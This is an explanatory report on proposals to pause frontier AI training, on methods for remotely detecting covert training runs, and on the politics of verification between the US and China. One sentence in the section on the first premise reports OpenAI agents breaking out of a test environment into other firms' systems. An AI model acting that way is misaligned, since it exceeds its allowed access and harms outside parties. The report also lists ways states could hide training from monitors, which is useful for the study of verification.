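# Pausing Frontier AI Training to Develop Remote Detection of Covert Training Runs

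## The idea and the problem it is meant to solve

A pause on frontier AI training is a temporary halt to the computations that produce or substantially improve the most capable AI models of the day. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. No general halt followed, and the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation.

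A halt is difficult partly because the companies and states competing in AI distrust each other and cannot reliably tell from a distance whether a rival has stopped training or has only said so. One response is to build better monitoring first and agree on a halt afterwards. Another is to halt first, under whatever crude checks exist, and use the halt to develop remote detection. Remote detection means finding a hidden training run without entering the site, using satellite images, power and trade data, intercepted signals or other intelligence.

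### Training runs and the chips they need

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training searches for good values for these weights. The program takes a batch of text or other data, makes predictions, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the next batch. The longest and most expensive stage is pre-training, which gives a model its basic abilities. After training, people run the model on new inputs without changing the weights, which is called inference.

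The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so a single chip would need about 320 years for a run of that size, even at full speed. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their rated speed would finish in about a month. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so they are usually placed close together and joined by very fast links.

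The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the computation used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Advocates of a ten-year pause estimate in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going significantly beyond a model such as OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

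A halt on training looks enforceable only because training needs so much hardware. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that can be counted, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of them, according to the UN board. The other inputs are harder to track, since algorithms and data are compact and easy to copy, and electricity has many other uses.

### What a halt would leave running

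A pause needs a stated limit, and the simplest is a maximum number of FLOP for any training run. Such a rule would prevent the training of the next generation of frontier models but let people keep using the current one, since inference changes no weights. Advocates of the ten-year pause count on the economic value of inference to make their plan bearable.

Research experiments are a harder case because many of them are small training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, limits training with FLOP thresholds and uses separate legal prohibitions for research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Limits on research then need their own monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 candidate mechanisms, including whistleblowers, search warrants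 and reviews of training code, though some of the 28 are not yet ready for use.

The gap matters because better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit on operations may hold back the frontier less in the third year of a pause than in the first. Existing models can also do some of the research. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of agents running Anthropic's Claude models closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still,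 much of the agents' work was inference, which a ban on large training runs would not have prevented.

In a small example of a halt, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the halt did not cover smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up part of the lost time.

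### Why rivals want proof

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue, although both would prefer that both stop. If the companies are really in this position, proof that a rival has stopped training does not help by itself, because continuing is still the better choice. Proof helps only by letting each side respond to cheating with a penalty or by resuming its own training. In a milder situation, called an assurance game, each player would gladly stop if the others did and fears only stopping alone, so proof that the others have stopped would remove most of the obstacle.

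Anthropic's June statement fits the assurance game. The company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed for developers to verify each other's restraint, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It adds that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and terms that specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A single laboratory could stop on its own, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in front. The company is predicting what it would do under conditions that do not yet exist, and has not committed to doing it.

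Anthropic is pessimistic about the monitoring. It writes that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead. Verification regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, which is longer than Anthropic thinks the world has. Anthropic also distinguishes verifiability from detectability, a lower standard that requires only a chance of noticing a breach. It considers even detectability much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies.

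An instrument that catches half of all covert training runs may well deter a cautious cheat, but it gives the other side little ground for confidence that nobody is cheating. Suppose a government puts the probability that its rival is secretly training at p, and its instruments would catch such a run with probability d and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability of cheating falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). With p at 30 per cent and d at 50 per cent, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 18 per cent. With d at 90 per cent, it falls to about 4 per cent.

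A few weeks later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the companies published an open letter on the same problem, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with a count of 1,224 signatures. The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter. A count made on the day of publication put the signatories at about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Anthropic heavily over-represented.

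"Pacing" is broader than "pausing". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified level of capability, which may mean slowing down without ever stopping. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, complained that the letter played down the danger. The order of events matters for the idea of pausing first, because the signatories want the tools built now so that a slowdown is possible later. Their letter supports the research but does not directly support halting training to do it.

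Governments have not gone as far as the letter. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence," but it has no verification or enforcement mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

### Where a run can hide, and how outsiders can look

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system of declarations. Owners of large computing clusters confidentially report what they have and what they do with it, and a verifier checks that the reports are true and complete. The paper defines large-scale use as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and notes that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

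Under such a system, an operator can carry out a covert training run in two ways. It can use a declared cluster for an undeclared purpose, for instance by training a new model on machines that supposedly serve customers. Or it can use an undeclared cluster, which could be a secret building, a hidden section of a known data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many places and working together.

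Finding a secret data centre and detecting covert training in a declared one require quite different evidence. A secret data centre still needs chips, construction, electricity and cooling, any of which may reveal it. Outsiders already know about a declared data centre and expect it to produce a lot of heat, so the operator conceals what it is computing. Baker and colleagues describe a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how it is used.

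A cheat can misuse a declared cluster or use an undeclared one, and will choose whichever is less likely to be detected, so the chance of catching a cheat is roughly the lower of the two detection rates. If inspectors would expose the misuse of a declared cluster nine times in ten, but intelligence services would find an undeclared one only three times in ten, a careful cheat would be caught about three times in ten, and spending more on inspections would not change that. A cheat could also split the forbidden work evenly between the two and stay under both limits, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each limit at half the amount that matters. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable*, treat the detection of hidden capacity as the decisive sub-problem of the field.

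As for the means of looking, Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods into three classes according to whose cooperation each requires.

| Class | Cooperation needed | Methods | Examples of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote ("national technical means") | None, or very little, from the suspected state | Satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, placing the data centre in a power plant, buying through shell companies |
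| On-site ("access-dependent") | Consent of the state under inspection | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hiding hardware, doctoring logs, moving the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |
| Chip-based ("hardware-dependent") | Agreement on how manufacturers build chips | Tracking of chip locations, automatic reports of forbidden use | Altering the chip or its firmware, faking its location |

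"National technical means" is an old arms-control term for monitoring that a state does with its own instruments and without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to include whistleblowers, since they too can provide information without the other side granting access.

They rate remote methods as a good starting point for finding large facilities and odd patterns of power use or purchasing, but as weak against violations in software or concerted concealment. Inspections give firmer assurance but are more intrusive. Even an inspector on site would probably need chips that keep activity logs to establish what they had been computing, and the many advanced chips already in circulation have no built-in mechanisms for this. Remote detection is therefore most useful for finding undeclared clusters, and much less useful for exposing a false account of a declared one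 without help from the other two classes.

### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the case for pausing first comes down to four premises.

1. Rivals will enter and keep a pause only if each can verify that the others have stopped.
2. Remote detection, as it stands, cannot provide that assurance against a party that tries to hide a run.
3. Better detection is attainable, but it takes time, money and skilled people.
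4. A halt would supply these, and would limit how far frontier AI advances in the meantime.

The conclusion is that rivals should halt now, under the checks they have, and spend the halt on detection.

All four premises are empirical. The first is about how states and companies behave. The second is about how well instruments perform, which a government could test by hiding a cluster and sending a team to find it. The third and fourth contain forecasts. The conclusion also depends on the judgement that the dangers of continued training outweigh what the world loses by stopping, which no experiment can settle.

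There is good reason to accept the first premise for any substantial pause. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that pauses alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other states' systems. But a company can make a short halt on its own. Anthropic's six-week delay required nobody else's consent, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its model training after its agents broke out of a test environment and into other firms' systems in July 2026.

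Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI-risk firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology needed to be confident that China has stopped does not exist today. That is one adviser's opinion, but it agrees with what Wasil and colleagues say about concealment. The pause advocates in Mint disagree. They think the scale of a covert run would expose it, because the cheat would have to persuade the world for a long period that hundreds of thousands of chips were busy with profitable inference. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human auditors inside the laboratories could already enforce a slowdown. If auditors get in, better remote detection matters less for known laboratories, but just as much for undeclared sites.

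There is little evidence for the third premise. The UN board reports that expert estimates for building verification hardware into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. These estimates are only for chips, so they are little evidence of how fast satellite analysis or intelligence work could improve. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

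The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because the research does not obviously need a halt. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm amodo, describes pilot systems already under construction, including a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear history to advise preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. A halt might free skilled staff, but the dozens of engineers Anthropic moved during its delay went to safety, security and compliance work, which takes different skills from finding hidden data centres. The better argument for the fourth premise is that detection gets harder while researchers work on it. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips multiply and algorithms improve. A halt on training would slow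 only part of that, since factories would keep making chips unless the agreement covered them too.

### The circularity

Together, the first two premises threaten the conclusion. If rivals will keep a pause only when they can verify it, and they cannot yet do so from a distance, they will not keep the pause that is meant to produce the tools for remote verification.

The plan works only if existing checks are good enough to enforce a brief or sweeping halt, but too crude for a longer or more permissive one. If they could already hold rivals to any halt, new detection would seem less pressing, and if they could not enforce even a brief or sweeping one, the halt would never begin or would soon collapse. Sweeping halts are easier to check because an idle data centre is easier to verify than one that is running and claims to do only inference. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on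 AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, relying on inspectors and satellites, and switching the data centres back on only once better tools were available. Such a first phase would cost far more than a ban on training alone, because it would also stop the ordinary use of existing models in those data centres.

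## Proposals for a pause and their terms

Published proposals for a pause differ on whether good verification must exist before the pause begins or can follow later. The earliest calls addressed companies rather than states. The open letter of March 2023 used a product, GPT-4, as its limit. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers, ties the pause to test results instead. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only under set conditions. The scheme relies on someone reporting each failed test, which outsiders are even less likely to notice than a training run.

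### An interim deal before a durable one

A proposal from September 2026 comes closest to halting first and building detection afterwards. In its scenario, an American president who fears that superintelligence will escape human control calls an emergency meeting with the heads of the AI companies and his security advisers. The immediate worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the designing and training of their successors. Fortune reported that the same worry was central to the employees' July letter. Within two to four weeks, the government arranges an interim deal, which should provide about three months of extra time. A durable deal among all states follows, and then superintelligence is developed carefully if people want it.

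The argument's model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. A frightened government would not wait that long or trust an unfamiliar monitoring technology in its first week of use.

The interim deal might set strict requirements for data centres above a certain size to delay any model capable of recursive self-improvement, but it would not stop all training. American companies would sign a voluntary charter that states what they will not do and how they will check on each other. The United States could take the first steps alone because it leads China, but under the proposal it should not go far without a Chinese commitment. The government would verify compliance with methods it already trusts, namely intelligence services, satellites and inspections, and would concentrate on the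 few data centres large enough to train such a model. Better verification is a stated purpose of the halt, during which the government would put money and people into it on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines.

Three months is not long for that. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the monitoring equipment for a different US–China deal would take one to two years to prepare. Unless a crash programme works much faster, the interim deal would have to last four to eight times as long as its author plans. The author also does not say who would decide when the halt ends, or how to prevent that decision from being made by people who would profit from resuming or from never resuming.

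People also disagree about when to halt. The author would stop shortly before recursive self-improvement rather than now, partly because there is no political will to stop now and partly because experience with recent models has been useful. One reader replied that stopping at once is simpler than agreeing to stop later and then picking the right moment. An earlier halt would also give monitors more time to notice a covert run. Existing models already speed up work on their successors, so a cheat who starts from a more advanced model needs less time to reach a dangerous one.

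### A ban that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a much longer pause. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a single H100 would reach the lower threshold in about ten months, and a thousand of them would reach the upper one in about a month. Some existing models were trained with more compute than the upper threshold allows. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and neither was the most capable model of its day.

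The proposal sets low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. It acknowledges that a run of 10^24 FLOP will become more productive over time, and it lets the parties change the limits.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. Other states would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. MIRI wants them to join because a halt by the leaders alone would not last. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US–Chinese pause.

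*The Closing Window* (2026) restates the regime with more emphasis on hardware. States would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and use tamper-resistant monitoring to check that nobody trains on them illegally. Inference on existing models would remain legal, because those models are not catastrophically dangerous. If somebody built a catastrophically dangerous model, monitors would also have to check inference and find even small clusters capable of running that model. This is another reason to think a late halt is harder to verify than an early one.

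The treaty has no fixed end date and would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which MIRI thinks may take decades. MIRI considers the proposal technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The weakness of remote detection is less of a problem for this claim because the treaty would rely on it very little. Police and regulators in each country would help to find the chips, inspectors would have access to the sites, and satellites and spies would look for any chips that were unaccounted for. Verification is a condition of the treaty, and the halt is meant to give researchers time to work on AI safety rather than on detection. MIRI also proposes a staged version, in which governments start with weaker measures and build up to the full agreement.

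### Plan A and its two halts

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released "AI 2040: Plan A" on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and every other actor behaves as its interests suggest. The AI Futures Project writes that without those decisions, superintelligence would have arrived in the story in 2030.

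Plan A contains two halts with different purposes. The first comes near the beginning, when the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, probably under checks that machines are doing only inference. Negotiations continue during this halt. Semafor seems to mean this halt when it describes the plan as a temporary pause that lets the industry build "some scaffolding around safe development."

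Training then resumes under supervision. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that each side may audit. They set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it at the same rate in both countries. Existing companies continue to train the models and sell access to them.

The second halt begins when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) dates the agreement to 2029, the halt to 2035 and the restart to 2040. By then inspectors would be counting chips, developers would train only in audited clusters and research would be open to outsiders. The five-year halt is meant to let many expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The 2040 date is a guess about when that work will succeed.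 Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, adds that people should wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the AIs advise it.

Only the first halt resembles a pause to develop detection. If the monitoring equipment takes one to two years to prepare, governments will lack it for about that long after they sign, which favours starting with a halt on all new training. Even so, most of the development would concern equipment inside known data centres. The second halt depends on tools that already work but must keep improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing even during a pause that everybody obeys, so a covert project could reach the frozen frontier faster in the pause's fourth year than in its first.

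### Stopping the chips instead

A different approach is to make frontier training impractical on new hardware. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that such chips restrict certain operations needed for training. Designers could also make them run only approved models.

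Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday's *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* gives the example of a chip with the structure and weights of a single approved model built into it. Such chips exist, but few customers want hardware for a model that will be out of date within months. A pause on new models would remove that drawback. Once the new chips were plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones. An English version of the article in Mint would allow some chips capable of training to remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

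The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and are willing to do so if each can verify that the other has stopped. It sets no other trigger. The pause would last about ten years, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Controls would begin with the few firms that chip production depends on. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors.

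Until the old chips are gone, the plan needs verification as much as any other. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author, acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. He thinks the delay is tolerable because cheating would have to happen on a huge scale. He says GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did as much work as an H100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed, the total would be roughly 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, several hundred times MIRI's limit. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

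Fithian also expects most chips to be easy to register, since a company that buys $10 million worth of computers will declare them to save tax. That is a good argument about companies, but a government running a secret programme does not need the deduction. An advantage of the hardwired pause is that covert runs become harder as the old chips disappear, so detection may get easier with time. Intelligence services would then have to look for secret chip factories, which Fithian believes would be very hard to hide from agencies intent on finding them.

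A 2025 design for a global pause button also emphasizes hardware, but it puts detection before the halt. It was motivated by the fear that laboratories could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. The design would modify chips to enforce a ceiling on FLOP or limit the links between them, and would trace chips, components and users through the supply chain. Governments would build this system first and then use it to stop any run that exceeded the limit. This order avoids the circularity of pausing first, but it offers no protection while the tools are being built.

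### A pause within one country

A government could also begin with companies in its own country. AI Futures Project argues that the US government could order American companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to run inference for outside customers and must leave the rest idle. The group treats this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

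*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this pause with one in which safety research continues. In the first, a laboratory stops both capability and safety research and uses all its computing power for inference. In the second, it moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research and leaves the share for inference unchanged. For example, a laboratory that starts with 50 per cent of its computing power on capabilities, 10 per cent on safety and 40 per cent on inference would use 100 per cent for inference under the first pause. Under the second, it would use 60 per cent for safety research and 40 per cent for inference.

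The second rule is harder to enforce, though it sounds better. The first only requires an auditor to establish that the work is inference for outsiders, while the second requires the auditor to tell safety research from capability research, and AI Futures thinks most projects will be a mixture. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of safety work, since a firm that hid capability research there would pay for the computing and share the benefits with competitors. Even under the stricter rule, companies could generate training data before the pause and use it afterward, and their engineers could go on making inference more efficient.

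After the stopgap, companies might have to reserve 70 per cent of their computing for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. They might instead be limited to conducting AI research with models at least nine months old. A third option would cap estimated risk, for example at a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. All three require either auditors with deep access to the companies or good measurements of what the models can do. The pause would allow time to prepare such inspections, but inspecting American companies would not reveal a secret Chinese cluster.

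| Plan | What stops | Who must join | Start and end | Checks | Role of detection research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim deal (2026) | Training that could lead to recursive self-improvement | US companies, then China, later all states | Begins in an emergency; about three months, then a durable deal | Spies, satellites, inspections | A main purpose of the halt |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; some research | US and China, then nearly everyone | Ends when superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps after decades | Chip tracking, monitored sites, intelligence | A condition of the treaty |
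| Plan A (2026) | First all new training; later, progress beyond top experts | US and China, then others | Deal in 2029; second halt from 2035 to 2040 | Declarations, mutual audits, open research | Partly a purpose of the first halt; a condition of the second |
| Hardwired pause (2026) | Frontier training and production of chips for it | US and China, preferably others | Begins when both want it; about ten years | Chip registers, supply-chain control | Most needed early, while old chips remain |
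| Pause button (2025) | Training above a set ceiling | Global | Begins near a danger threshold | Modified chips, tracing | Comes before the halt |
| US domestic pause (2026) | All improvement of frontier models | US companies | Government order; ends when better rules are ready | Auditors, whistleblowers | Better inspection, but not remote detection |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

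The two company halts of 2026, OpenAI's after the July break-ins and Anthropic's six-week delay, were much smaller. Each company acted alone for safety or security reasons, not to build detection tools, and neither made its halt conditional on what competitors or China did.

Outsiders could confirm little about the postponement. They could read the announcements and see whether new models appeared, but Anthropic's schedule is private. Observers cannot tell a deliberate six-week delay from six weeks of waiting for chips or data unless they know when Anthropic would otherwise have begun. The eventual release date is also weak evidence, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

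Watching the data centres would not reliably show whether a company had stopped training either. If it turned off a whole training cluster, observers might notice the drop in power use. If it gave the same machines to paying customers, they would keep running and drawing power. Confirming that training had stopped would then require seeing the job schedules and logs, or talking to the staff who run them. AI Futures recommends using auditors with roughly the access of a privileged employee, and suggests that whistleblower interviews could be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh.

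Company pauses could still be useful to detection researchers. A firm that stops a large run knows exactly when it stopped and restarted. An outside team could try to work out both times from satellite images and power data, without the firm's help, and then check its answers against the firm's records. Such a trial would require only one company's consent. It would be a better test of how visible an open halt is than of how well a determined cheat could hide a run, but even this easier test would be useful.

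### Who would punish a great power?

A common objection to any agreement is that nobody can enforce it against the United States or China. MIRI's list of measures includes export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project to build superintelligence. A coalition that included both countries could use these against a smaller state. If either of the two cheated, the other would face a nuclear-armed rival with a large economy. Fithian concedes that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree to one.

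The threat that the other side would resume training, usually cited as the way a pause agreement could enforce itself, deters cheating only if the cheating is detected early. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that reciprocal restraint addresses the fear of falling behind only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. A country that is a year ahead when its cheating is discovered may have nothing to fear from a resumed race.

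Plan A adds a stronger threat. Each side would put its newest computers on territory the other can reach, so that either could destroy the other's computers if the deal collapsed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the scenario covers this threat at length but includes almost nothing about how the parties would settle a dispute before carrying it out. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a mutual ban. The critic doubts that any government would expose its most valuable investments on those terms.

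The same critic contrasts this arrangement with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can detect it. The sign of a dangerous AI project might instead be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. A government might also use the threat for other reasons. For example, China could gain by starting the mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

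False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of cheating, and the monitors detect 90 per cent of cheats but also raise an alarm over 5 per cent of honest parties. If an alarm sounds, the probability that the rival is cheating is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 per cent. A government might reasonably demand an inspection on that evidence, but it should not destroy the rival's data centres. An agreement with a severe penalty therefore needs more accurate detection than one in which the only penalty is that the parties stop cooperating.

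A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify, would welcome a better governance scheme, and still thought open research with mutual deterrence would be better than the present situation. Even if that is true, it does not explain why a government would sign. This objection applies less to the interim deal, which requires less of both sides. If the deal failed after three months, they would have lost a few months of training but kept all their chips.

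### Who keeps the lead?

Even with perfect verification, the parties would have to agree on terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI does not settle how power would be distributed, including who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits on capability and who inspects facilities with links to the military. Plan A makes its deal attractive to China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks those concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage instead, Beijing would see it as containment.

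*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an AI Futures estimate that the American lead is four to eight months, but puts the time a rival would need to catch up at about a year if American progress stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead partly because American progress also helps Chinese developers, who can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and may copy or steal new methods. An American pause would end some of that help.

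On these figures, the difficulty of reaching a deal depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. If the United States paused alone for three months, it might lose a quarter of its lead over China, and it would lose none if China paused too. Over five or ten years, a one-sided pause would eliminate the lead, while under a mutual freeze at current levels China would have to accept second place for the whole period. Plan A's common ceiling lets China catch up before the second halt. MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its treaty, although American companies could keep using their existing models and Chinese companies would not be allowed to train larger models to match them.

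Plan A expects China to accept because it is losing the race and would prefer a draw. *Is it Actually a Deal?* is less sure, because China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other things, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month lag in AI will be fatal. The Plan A side replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want the deal, but the United States would have more. The side that is behind generally has the stronger motive. This suggests that a deal is most likely when neither government is sure who will win, which is also when each will be most worried about a hidden project on the other side.

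Plan A would also give government monitors physical access to nearly all AI activity, including what users type. The critic finds this alarming in a future where most business and politics runs through AI. A Plan A author answered that the alternatives would concentrate power even more, and that the plan could still work if a much larger share of inference were private. But auditors could then inspect less, and cheating would be easier to hide.

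### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

Neither government has adopted any of these plans. Late in 2026, both were still refusing to slow AI through regulation, even after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for rules on the pace of frontier development. The two governments' September agreement on a dialogue does not require either to declare its chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run, which are the first steps in almost every plan described here.

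The idea has drawn some interest in China outside government. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has analysed Anthropic's June statement and describes it as an initiative to pause frontier development under strict limitations to gain time for safety work. That reading is rather generous, since Anthropic made no commitments. Academic commentary is also poor evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

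Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, harder than the chips or the monitoring. He also thinks it could change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks began crippling important infrastructure. The interim deal is based on a similar expectation, that a president will become frightened enough to act before the tools are ready. An American president could then start by pausing training at domestic companies through executive action. A longer pause would still need Beijing's consent, and the two governments would have to agree on terms of access for inspectors, which their dialogue has so far left out.

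## What can be seen of a training run from outside

How easily outsiders can find a covert training run depends mostly on its size. The total number of operations in a run is

C = N × R × u × t

where N is the number of chips, R is the rated speed of each chip, u is the utilisation (the share of that speed the chips reach in practice) and t is the running time. For a given C, an operator can use many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer.

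*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI computing, puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Fithian's figures for GPT-6 Astra imply a run of about the same size. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 500,000 of them would finish such a run in about 29 days.

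The number of chips determines how much power a data centre needs. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of cooling and everything else on the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt for a complete AI data centre, including chips.

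| H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations | Power | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 29 days | 750 MW | about $22 billion |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 150 MW | about $4.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 15 MW | about $450 million |

All three runs use the same energy, about 530 GWh, which is what Seattle uses in three weeks. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the power, and therefore the amount of cooling and electrical equipment that a satellite could photograph. A model that took four years to train would be obsolete by the time it was finished in an open race, but it might still be the most advanced in the world during a long pause.

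A low legal limit makes remote detection much harder. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's limit in a month while drawing only about 1.5 MW, roughly the power of fifteen modern AI server racks. No satellite image would reveal a violation of that size, which helps explain why MIRI's treaty depends on tracking chips.

Newer chips do more work for the same power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's later site in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power (power for the computers alone), or 0.85 kW each. Cooling and other overheads usually add 20 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that Google's site in Nebraska will need only 0.44 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent in 2028. Chinese chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Inner Mongolia, or 2.1 kW each. The computers for a run using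 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw about 210 MW with Huawei's current hardware, 85 MW with Colossus 2's and 44 MW with the hardware projected for Google's site in 2028.

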